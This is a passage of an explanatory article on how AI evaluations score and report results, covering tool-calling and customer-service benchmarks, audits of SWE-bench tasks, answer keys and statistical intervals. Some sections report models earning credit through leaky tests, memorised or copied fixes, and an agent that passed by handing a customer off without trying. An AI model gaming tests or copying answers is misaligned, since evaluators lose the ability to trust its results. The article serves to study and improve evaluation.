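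Because nothing has to run, the method works for thousands of functions. It can also test whether a model abstains when none of the available functions fits the request. But it can't show whether a call would have worked, and it may reject a different call that would have done the same job.

Running the call and checking the result avoids both problems, but real services change, and an evaluator can't cancel real deliveries for a test. So later versions of the leaderboard also use simulated systems. According to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 3 added conversations with several turns, and version 4 added web search and memory.

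These longer tasks are much harder for models. LLM Reference, a website that copies the official results, lists Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning in fifth place on version 4, with 69.6% overall. The model scored 88.3% on curated calls graded by syntax tree, but 58.9% on tasks with several turns and 54.0% on memory. The official leaderboard was last updated in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

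### Checking the final state after a conversation

A customer-service agent may make a dozen calls in a conversation, and many different sequences can be right. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore ignore the sequence and compare the database at the end with the one that a correct conversation would leave. One language model plays the customer. The agent talks to that customer, reads a policy document and calls functions that look up or change records in a simulated shop or airline. The score for a task is

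r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise each is 0.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. The shop's policy allows either the return or the exchange, but not both, so she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up any information it needs.

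The method needs tasks with only one right outcome. The researchers ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with low success rates for ambiguity. They also acknowledge that a pass may not prove success, since the agent could return the bottle without the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that a check of the final state does not measure the agent's efficiency or the quality of the conversation.

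Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. It can reveal differences in consistency that single-attempt scores miss. A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), added telecom tasks in which the customer also has to take actions. In a single attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on these as on airline tasks (49%), but pass^k generally fell faster on the telecom tasks as k increased.

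The current version, τ³-bench, adds banking tasks that require an agent to search 698 documents for the right procedures. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that these tasks take 9.5 calls on average. The table compares the original results with those for banking. The last column shows what pass^k would be if every task had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Tasks | k | pass^1 | pass^k | (pass^1)^k |
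|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Retail | 8 | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Banking | 4 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Banking | 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

All three models' pass^k scores were far higher than the values in the last column, so they must have solved some tasks reliably. But each model also solved many tasks only some of the time. GPT-5.5 was both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-5.2. Its pass^4 was 55% of its pass^1, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2.

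Scores have risen since. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% at the start of December 2026, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best models had already passed 80% on the older retail, airline and telecom tasks. Finding the right documents is only part of what makes the banking tasks hard. When Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents directly in March, the best score was still about 40%.

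### When an exact check gives the wrong verdict

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), three experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four function-calling benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Grading method | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | Syntax tree and simulated state | 40 of 200 |
| τ²-Bench | Database and required text | 11 of 112 |
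| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 12 of 89 |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 29 of 95 |

Eight of the 11 errors on τ²-Bench were failures that should have been passes. In one case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights would cost in total. The agent made all the right changes and correctly answered $708, but the check required "1628", a total that included reservations she had just cancelled.

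The other three passed but should have failed. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without trying. The expected outcome was an unchanged database, so the agent passed. A check of the final state can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses a request from one that does nothing.

These error rates come from one model per benchmark, and a different model could trigger different errors. The researchers also propose their own benchmark, which gives them a reason to look for faults in others. But the maintainers of τ-bench evidently agree that it had faults. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes corrections to wrong expected actions in the older tasks, and many of these corrections came from outside audits. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, and the original benchmark had only 165 tasks. Scores from before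 and after the fixes are therefore not comparable.

Such errors also affect agents that operate websites. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failing grades it audited across five benchmarks were wrong, either because the check rejected acceptable work or because the task was broken. It reviewed only failures, so this figure doesn't include undeserved passes.

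### How unit tests score code

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. For larger jobs, the standard design comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and must write a change. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, to confirm that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

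Wrong programs can pass tests because the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. A leap-year function that fails on 1900 passes any set of tests that includes no century years. Adding tests reduces the problem but rarely eliminates it, since most functions have far more possible inputs than anyone can try.

Tests reject correct programs when they check for something the request didn't mention. Developers usually write tests for one particular solution, so the tests may depend on its function names, error messages or handling of cases the request left open.

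Wrong programs that pass the tests also limit how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a developer keeps generating solutions until one passes. If 20% of a model's attempts are right and another 5% are wrong but pass anyway, the accepted solution will be right 80% of the time (0.20/0.25), however many attempts the developer allows.

### What leaky tests reward

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), Zhang studied what happens when developers train a model on tests that accept wrong programs. Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 tests for each of the same tasks. For each of five random seeds, Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the MBPP tests and the other for passing the MBPP+ tests.

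The first copy earned rewards for 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected. An audit verified that 1,342 of these, or 47.57%, were wrong. Most of the rest were rejected for other reasons. Some extra tests used inputs that the task didn't allow, required a different convention or ran out of time, and some rejected correct code. Counting every rejection as wrong code would have roughly doubled the number of programs counted as wrong.

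The 95% confidence interval for the 47.57% figure runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. If the 2,821 programs were independent, the interval would be only about 46% to 49%. But a weak test accepts the same mistake repeatedly, so the errors cluster on certain tasks, and the sample is about as informative as 66 independent programs.

Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data, but not this percentage, which the paper labels exploratory. It also depended on the audit's rules, falling from 68.84% as Zhang excluded more rejections that weren't the model's fault. The share was 45.37% and 62.78% for two other small models, so it seems to be large, but its exact size is uncertain.

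The preregistered results are firmer. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task to identify tasks with leaky tests. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs later failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A developer can therefore find most of the leaky tests before training with little compute.

Training on the leaky tests did little harm to the model's ability. On new tasks, the copy trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the true difference is probably below 0.75 points. The leaky tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points. The training reinforced some wrong programs, just as rewarding right answers can reinforce unsound reasoning, but those programs didn't become more common over 400 training steps. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

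Weak tests also affect larger benchmarks. Zhang cites a 2026 audit by Rajan, which found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks audited in SWE-bench Verified and another coding task set had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution.

### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed a larger set and removed unfair tasks. It became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

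At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that didn't appear in the task description, so many correct solutions failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
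- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Because the audit covered only hard tasks, it was good at finding tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient, since o3 would often pass a task with lenient tests.

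Some models had prior information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that was missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning trace included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. An overly strict test can therefore give a higher score to a model that has already seen the answer.

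OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 34.1%. Both groups looked only at tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed other broken tasks.

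Some broken tasks can still be solved. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the fault that the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task easier. That leaves about 25% with faults that should mostly make a correct solution fail. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, similarly found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The best model scored 80.3%, more than the roughly 75% it could have reached by failing all of that 25%, so it must have passed some of them, either by guessing what the tests required or by knowing the original fix. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

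No single benchmark has taken its place. Artificial Analysis now runs several, including FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks that tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which corrects the checks for version 4.0's 66 tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

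### How far execution can settle the question

Many evaluators prefer execution to an LLM judge because execution is objective. The same program normally gets the same result on the same test, and a fluent explanation can't change that result. Yao and colleagues argue that comparing databases can replace subjective and noisy human judgements.

LLM judges can be erratic. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, about what would result if each task were an independent random draw with a 69% chance of success. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, so not all of the variation came from the judge.

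But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. In the same audit, rule-based checks were wrong on 51 of 312 tasks (16%) and LLM judges on 41 of 184 (22%). The judge on MCP-Atlas had a lower error rate than the exact checks on BFCL. The models and tasks differed, so these results don't fairly compare the two methods, but they show that objective checks can have high error rates.

Repeating a faulty test doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong verdict every time, whereas an evaluator can average several verdicts from a judge that makes random mistakes. In training, a faulty test keeps rewarding the same wrong program. However, anyone can inspect the test, show exactly what is wrong and correct it for everyone, as τ-bench's maintainers did.

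Execution is the best available check on whatever the tests cover, provided someone has checked the tests. It does not measure anything else, such as whether code is readable or secure, or whether an agent asked permission before spending a customer's money.

Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, uses exact checks for facts about the final state and an LLM judge only for matters such as message quality. The judge can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of the benchmark's 420 verdicts, though on different tasks from those in the audit. In all 19 disagreements, the experts would have passed work that the benchmark failed, and in at least 17 of them the work had failed an exact check.

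## How the results are reported

After a model has finished answering, the evaluator extracts each answer, compares it with the key, decides how to count unreadable responses and combines the results. Choices made in these steps can move the published score by several points, and some can reverse the order of two models.

### Extracting the answer

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, measured the effect of answer extraction on eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters). The models answered 5,700 questions from a corrected version of MMLU. The researchers extracted the answers in several ways, including using xFinder, a language model trained to find the chosen option, and searching for text patterns such as "The answer is C".

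| Prompt | Accuracy with text patterns | Accuracy with xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step, then answer | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Answer in a fixed format | 57.7% | 58.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning seems to make no difference when text patterns extract the answers, but it adds 2.3 points when xFinder extracts them. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step responses but in only 0.6% of the fixed-format ones, so most of the benefit did not show up in their results.

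xFinder makes mistakes too. Four people extracted the answers from 1,000 responses by hand. On step-by-step responses, their agreement with one another (measured by kappa) was 0.97, compared with 0.90 between people and the larger version of xFinder. Most disagreements involved responses that people considered invalid. In one, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then chose Africa. When the researchers built 1,000 contradictory responses like this, xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them.

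xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. In one test, the text endorsed no option, but xFinder returned a letter 59% of the time, and 68% of those letters matched the answer key. A model can therefore get credit for an answer that the extractor worked out. Molfese and colleagues suggest that the true scores in science and maths may be higher than those they measured, but these errors would inflate the measured scores.

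A grader can reject a correct answer even when it was extracted correctly. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00".

### Responses without an answer

Some responses contain no answer to extract, because the model refused or reached the token limit. An evaluator can count these as wrong or leave them out. *Keel* (2026), a paper about improving small models by editing their weights, reports accuracy both ways for the same 512 questions.

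| Model | Cut off at the limit | Accuracy, cut-off answers wrong | Accuracy, finished answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.9% | 34.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B after an earlier edit | 34.6% | 40.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 29.3% | 62.1% | 87.8% |

The edit raised the small model's score by 6.2 points under one scoring rule and lowered it by 2.5 points under the other. The edited model finished more answers, and the extra answers were probably to harder questions. Leaving out unfinished answers therefore means comparing the two versions on different sets of questions.

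It is usually better to count responses without an answer as wrong, since they don't help the user. But the evaluator chooses the token limit, and a low limit can penalise a model for being wordy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an MMLU test that allowed 16 tokens per response and counted any response without a letter as wrong. Most of these responses were wordy answers that the limit cut off.

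The safest approach is to count missing answers as failures and also report how many there were, since a developer would fix them differently from wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues do this in Humanity's First Exam, separating wrong answers from refusals, cut-off responses and other failures to answer. Only Anthropic's models refused, and cut-off responses mainly affected the smaller Anthropic models, which reasoned at great length.

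### Wrong answer keys

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found the key wrong on 34 of these. Yue and Vance found it wrong on 29 of the other 35 and left the remaining six unresolved.

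One of the 69 questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only domestic production.

Looking for unanimous disagreement among models misses many wrong answer keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set of questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. Together, the two reviews found 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. These wrong keys matter little for a weak model, but a model that scores 93% has only about 378 recorded errors. If it answered all 114 questions correctly, 30% of its recorded errors would be errors in the key.

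The error rate is much higher in some subjects. In the earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

Unanimous models can also be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models all disagreed with the key on 6 of 198 GPQA questions, and that the models were wrong on four of the six. In one, they all made the same assumption about a rotating object and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Models tend to make similar mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong on a question about images, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their errors had been unrelated. Disagreement with the key is a good reason to check a question, but a person who knows the subject should decide whether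 the key is wrong.

Checking only disputed questions also favours the models, because it can turn a recorded error into a success but always misses wrong answers in the key that the models happened to match.

Correcting answer keys doesn't always change a ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a test of twelve models on medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of the hardest questions and flagged 125 of them as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing those 125 questions left the order of the models unchanged, but all twelve models had missed 65 of them, so removing those 65 could not have changed the order. On GSM8K, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the benchmark's revision, according to the Stanford AI Lab. When most models score close to 100%, a few bad questions can determine the ranking.

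Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces an error in the answer key of JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It also describes a virology question that became ambiguous when MMLU-Pro's creators expanded the options from four to ten, because one new option, written by GPT-4 Turbo, was also defensible.

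### Errors in reference records

Structured-output benchmarks need a whole reference record for each question, so there are more values to get wrong. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, write that every public benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent records. For example, some of the reference records for a set of financial texts included a type of detail that others lacked. But they give examples instead of error rates, and their company, Cleanlab, sells the software that found the errors. No independent audit seems to have confirmed how common the problem is.

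Singh and colleagues checked five random samples of 100 text records from their Structured Output Benchmark and estimated that about 3% still contained errors after people and a language model had reviewed them. They corrected the errors they found, but a similar share probably remains in the records they didn't sample. The top two models on the text part of the benchmark differ by only 0.2 points in value accuracy.

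### How weights shape an overall score

Singh and colleagues combine their results into one overall score, which shows how much a ranking can depend on weights. For each measure, they first average over the three sources:

average = (13,054 × text + 602 × documents + 343 × meetings) / 13,999

The weights reflect the number of records and the complexity of their schemas. Text gets 93.2% of the weight, documents 4.3% and meetings 2.5%. If GPT-5.4's value accuracy on meetings rose from 18% to 100%, its average value accuracy would rise by only two points.

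The overall score is then the plain average of seven measures, so the improvement would raise it by just 0.3 points. Four of the seven concern structure, and two of these, schema compliance and correct types, have identical values for every model. This is why GPT-5.4 comes first overall even though two models have higher value accuracy. The table also shows value accuracy when each source counts equally.

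| Model | Overall rank | Value accuracy, published weights | Value accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 79.8% | 51.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2 | 80.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 79.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 | 77.8% | 54.9% |

With equal weights, Gemma 4 31B moves to first place and GPT-5.4 falls to seventh. But equal weights make the result noisier, because 115 meetings count as much as 5,000 text records. A company that processes only meetings should use the meeting scores instead of either average.

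Missing results affect the ranking too. The meeting transcripts were too long for Phi-4, so it has no score for that source. Its average on the other sources is 0.850, which would put it around eighth. Singh and colleagues multiply each overall score by the share of records the model attempted, which lowers Phi-4's score to 0.831 and puts it 18th.

Averaging over whole records instead of fields can also change how models compare. In Goh and Mueller's tests on insurance claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both got 77.5% of fields right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40% of records fully right and Gemini 3 Pro only 30%. Field scores are suitable when a person will correct the mistakes, and record scores when a single wrong field makes the record useless.

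### How wide the interval should be

By the standard-error formula given earlier, a model that answers 80% of 200 independent questions correctly has a 95% interval of ±5.5 points. The formula is too optimistic when questions come in related groups, such as five questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may miss all five. For groups of equal size, the interval grows by a factor of

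√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.73 and the interval becomes ±9.6 points. With a correlation of 1, the 200 questions are worth only 40, and the interval is ±12.4 points.

Repeated runs cause the same problem when their results are treated as independent. Five runs of 200 questions give 1,000 results and an apparent interval of ±2.5 points. But if the model succeeds on the same questions every time, the later runs add no information, and the interval should stay at the ±5.5 points of a single run. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites a finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)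 cites a 2026 study by Messing in which typical published standard errors were 40% to 60% too small.

Evaluators can also get narrower intervals by making more assumptions. NIST analysed results from 22 models with a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but they rely on the method's assumptions about the questions. The method can also reveal odd questions. On GPQA, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

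### Comparing two models

Suppose Model A and Model B answer the same 200 questions, and A gets 160 right while B gets 152. Because the questions are the same, the evaluator can compare the models one question at a time with McNemar's test, described earlier for reworded questions. If the models had answered different questions, the difference of 4 percentage points would have an interval of about ±8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

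| | Only A right | Only B right | χ² | Interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models usually agree | 10 | 2 | 5.33 | 4 ± 3.3 points |
| Models often disagree | 28 | 20 | 1.33 | 4 ± 6.8 points |

The lead is significant in the first row, where χ² is above 3.84, but not in the second. (An exact version of the test is safer with only 12 disagreements, and its result is still significant, at p = 0.04.) The two accuracy scores are the same in both rows, so a reader with only the scores can't tell which case applies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their results. It also gives a formula for paired comparisons when questions come in groups, since McNemar's test doesn't account for the grouping.

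Leaderboards add another difficulty because they compare many models at once. With 21 models there are 210 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about ten significant differences.

### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Hariri and colleagues, who found that pass@k needs many runs to give a stable ranking, propose estimating each question's success rate by Bayesian statistics. They start by assuming that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then update this with the results. If a model succeeds in cᵢ of N runs on question i, the estimate for that question is

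pᵢ = (cᵢ + 1) / (N + 2)

The overall estimate is the average of pᵢ over all M questions, and its variance is

σ² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (M²(N + 3))

The estimate ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the method adds only a measure of uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues advise against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because, for two models with the same σ, it requires a gap of about 3.9σ, while their own formula gives 95% confidence in the order at a gap of 2.3σ.

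The starting assumption pulls every estimate towards 50%. If a model always solves the same 24 of 30 problems and fails the other six, its accuracy is 80%. After ten runs, however, the Bayesian estimate is 75%, with an interval of about 72% to 78% that excludes the true figure. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the ordinary average and multiplying σ by (N + 2)/N, a conversion that Hariri and colleagues also derive. The interval is then 77% to 83%. It applies only to performance on those 30 problems, not on similar ones.

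The method also handles more than two outcomes, such as right, right in the wrong format, refused and wrong. The evaluator gives each outcome a weight. A weight of 1 for right answers in the wrong format produces ordinary accuracy, and a weight of 0 produces usable accuracy, so the evaluator can report both figures, each with an interval, from one set of results.

### What developers and testers publish

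Nwadike and colleagues found, based on announcements and model cards from 2024 and 2025, that developers mostly report answer accuracy. Some publishers now report more, such as the pass^k results in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam and Sierra's customer-service tests. Artificial Analysis averages results over several runs, which hides whether a model fails on the same questions each time.

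Measures of reasoning are less consistent, as Davies and Bearman's review of faithfulness tests showed. Format results come mostly from specialised benchmarks, such as the one by Singh and colleagues. Someone choosing a model therefore often has to combine figures from tests with different prompts, settings and scoring rules.

Official guidance is voluntary and mostly covers how to run a test. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, has a section on analysing and reporting results. It was open for comment until the end of March 2026. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, including from people who use evaluation reports.

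The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific. It calls for standard errors or intervals with every result, several runs per question, and a clear statement of how the evaluator combined them. Under the guide, an average alone is not enough. Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, provider, settings and code version. The guide recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, because otherwise a prompt may suit only the questions used to adjust it. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

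### A model results table

The courier company from the earlier example could report its system's results as follows. The system reads an email, works out the delivery charge and returns a JSON record with six fields. The company runs it five times on each of 200 emails from different customers. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer (refused or cut off) | 3.0% | ±1.5 | 1,000 responses |
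| Accuracy: right charge in any readable format | 81.0% | ±4.7 | 1,000 responses |
| Schema compliance | 93.0% | ±2.4 | 1,000 responses |
| Usable accuracy: right charge and accepted by the program | 78.0% | ±5.0 | 1,000 responses |
| Value accuracy | 88.0% | ±2.8 | 6,000 fields |
| Whole record correct | 71.0% | ±5.5 | 1,000 responses |
| Usable in at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 88.0% | ±4.5 | 200 emails |
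| Usable in all five runs (pass^5) | 66.0% | ±6.6 | 200 emails |
| Sound reasoning, among usable answers | 88% | ±6.4 | 100 traces read by experts |
| Faithfulness | Not tested | – | – |
| Gain in usable accuracy over the previous version | 5.0 points | ±3.6 | Same 200 emails |

Responses without an answer count as failures in every accuracy row. The interval for usable accuracy is ±5.0 points because the company treats the five runs of each email as a group. Treating all 1,000 responses as independent would have given ±2.6 points.

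Below the table, the company should list the settings that the international guide asks for, the token limit, the rule for extracting answers, and who checked the reference records. If an LLM judge rather than experts had assessed the reasoning, the company would also need to report the judge's error rates and correct for them.

Readers can learn things from these rows that no single score could show. About 69% of responses are usable and soundly reasoned (0.78 × 0.88). Fixing the format alone could raise usable accuracy by at most three points, to 81%. The system succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 44 of the 200 emails, and running it again might help with those. It failed all five times on another 24, so the company should read those first.
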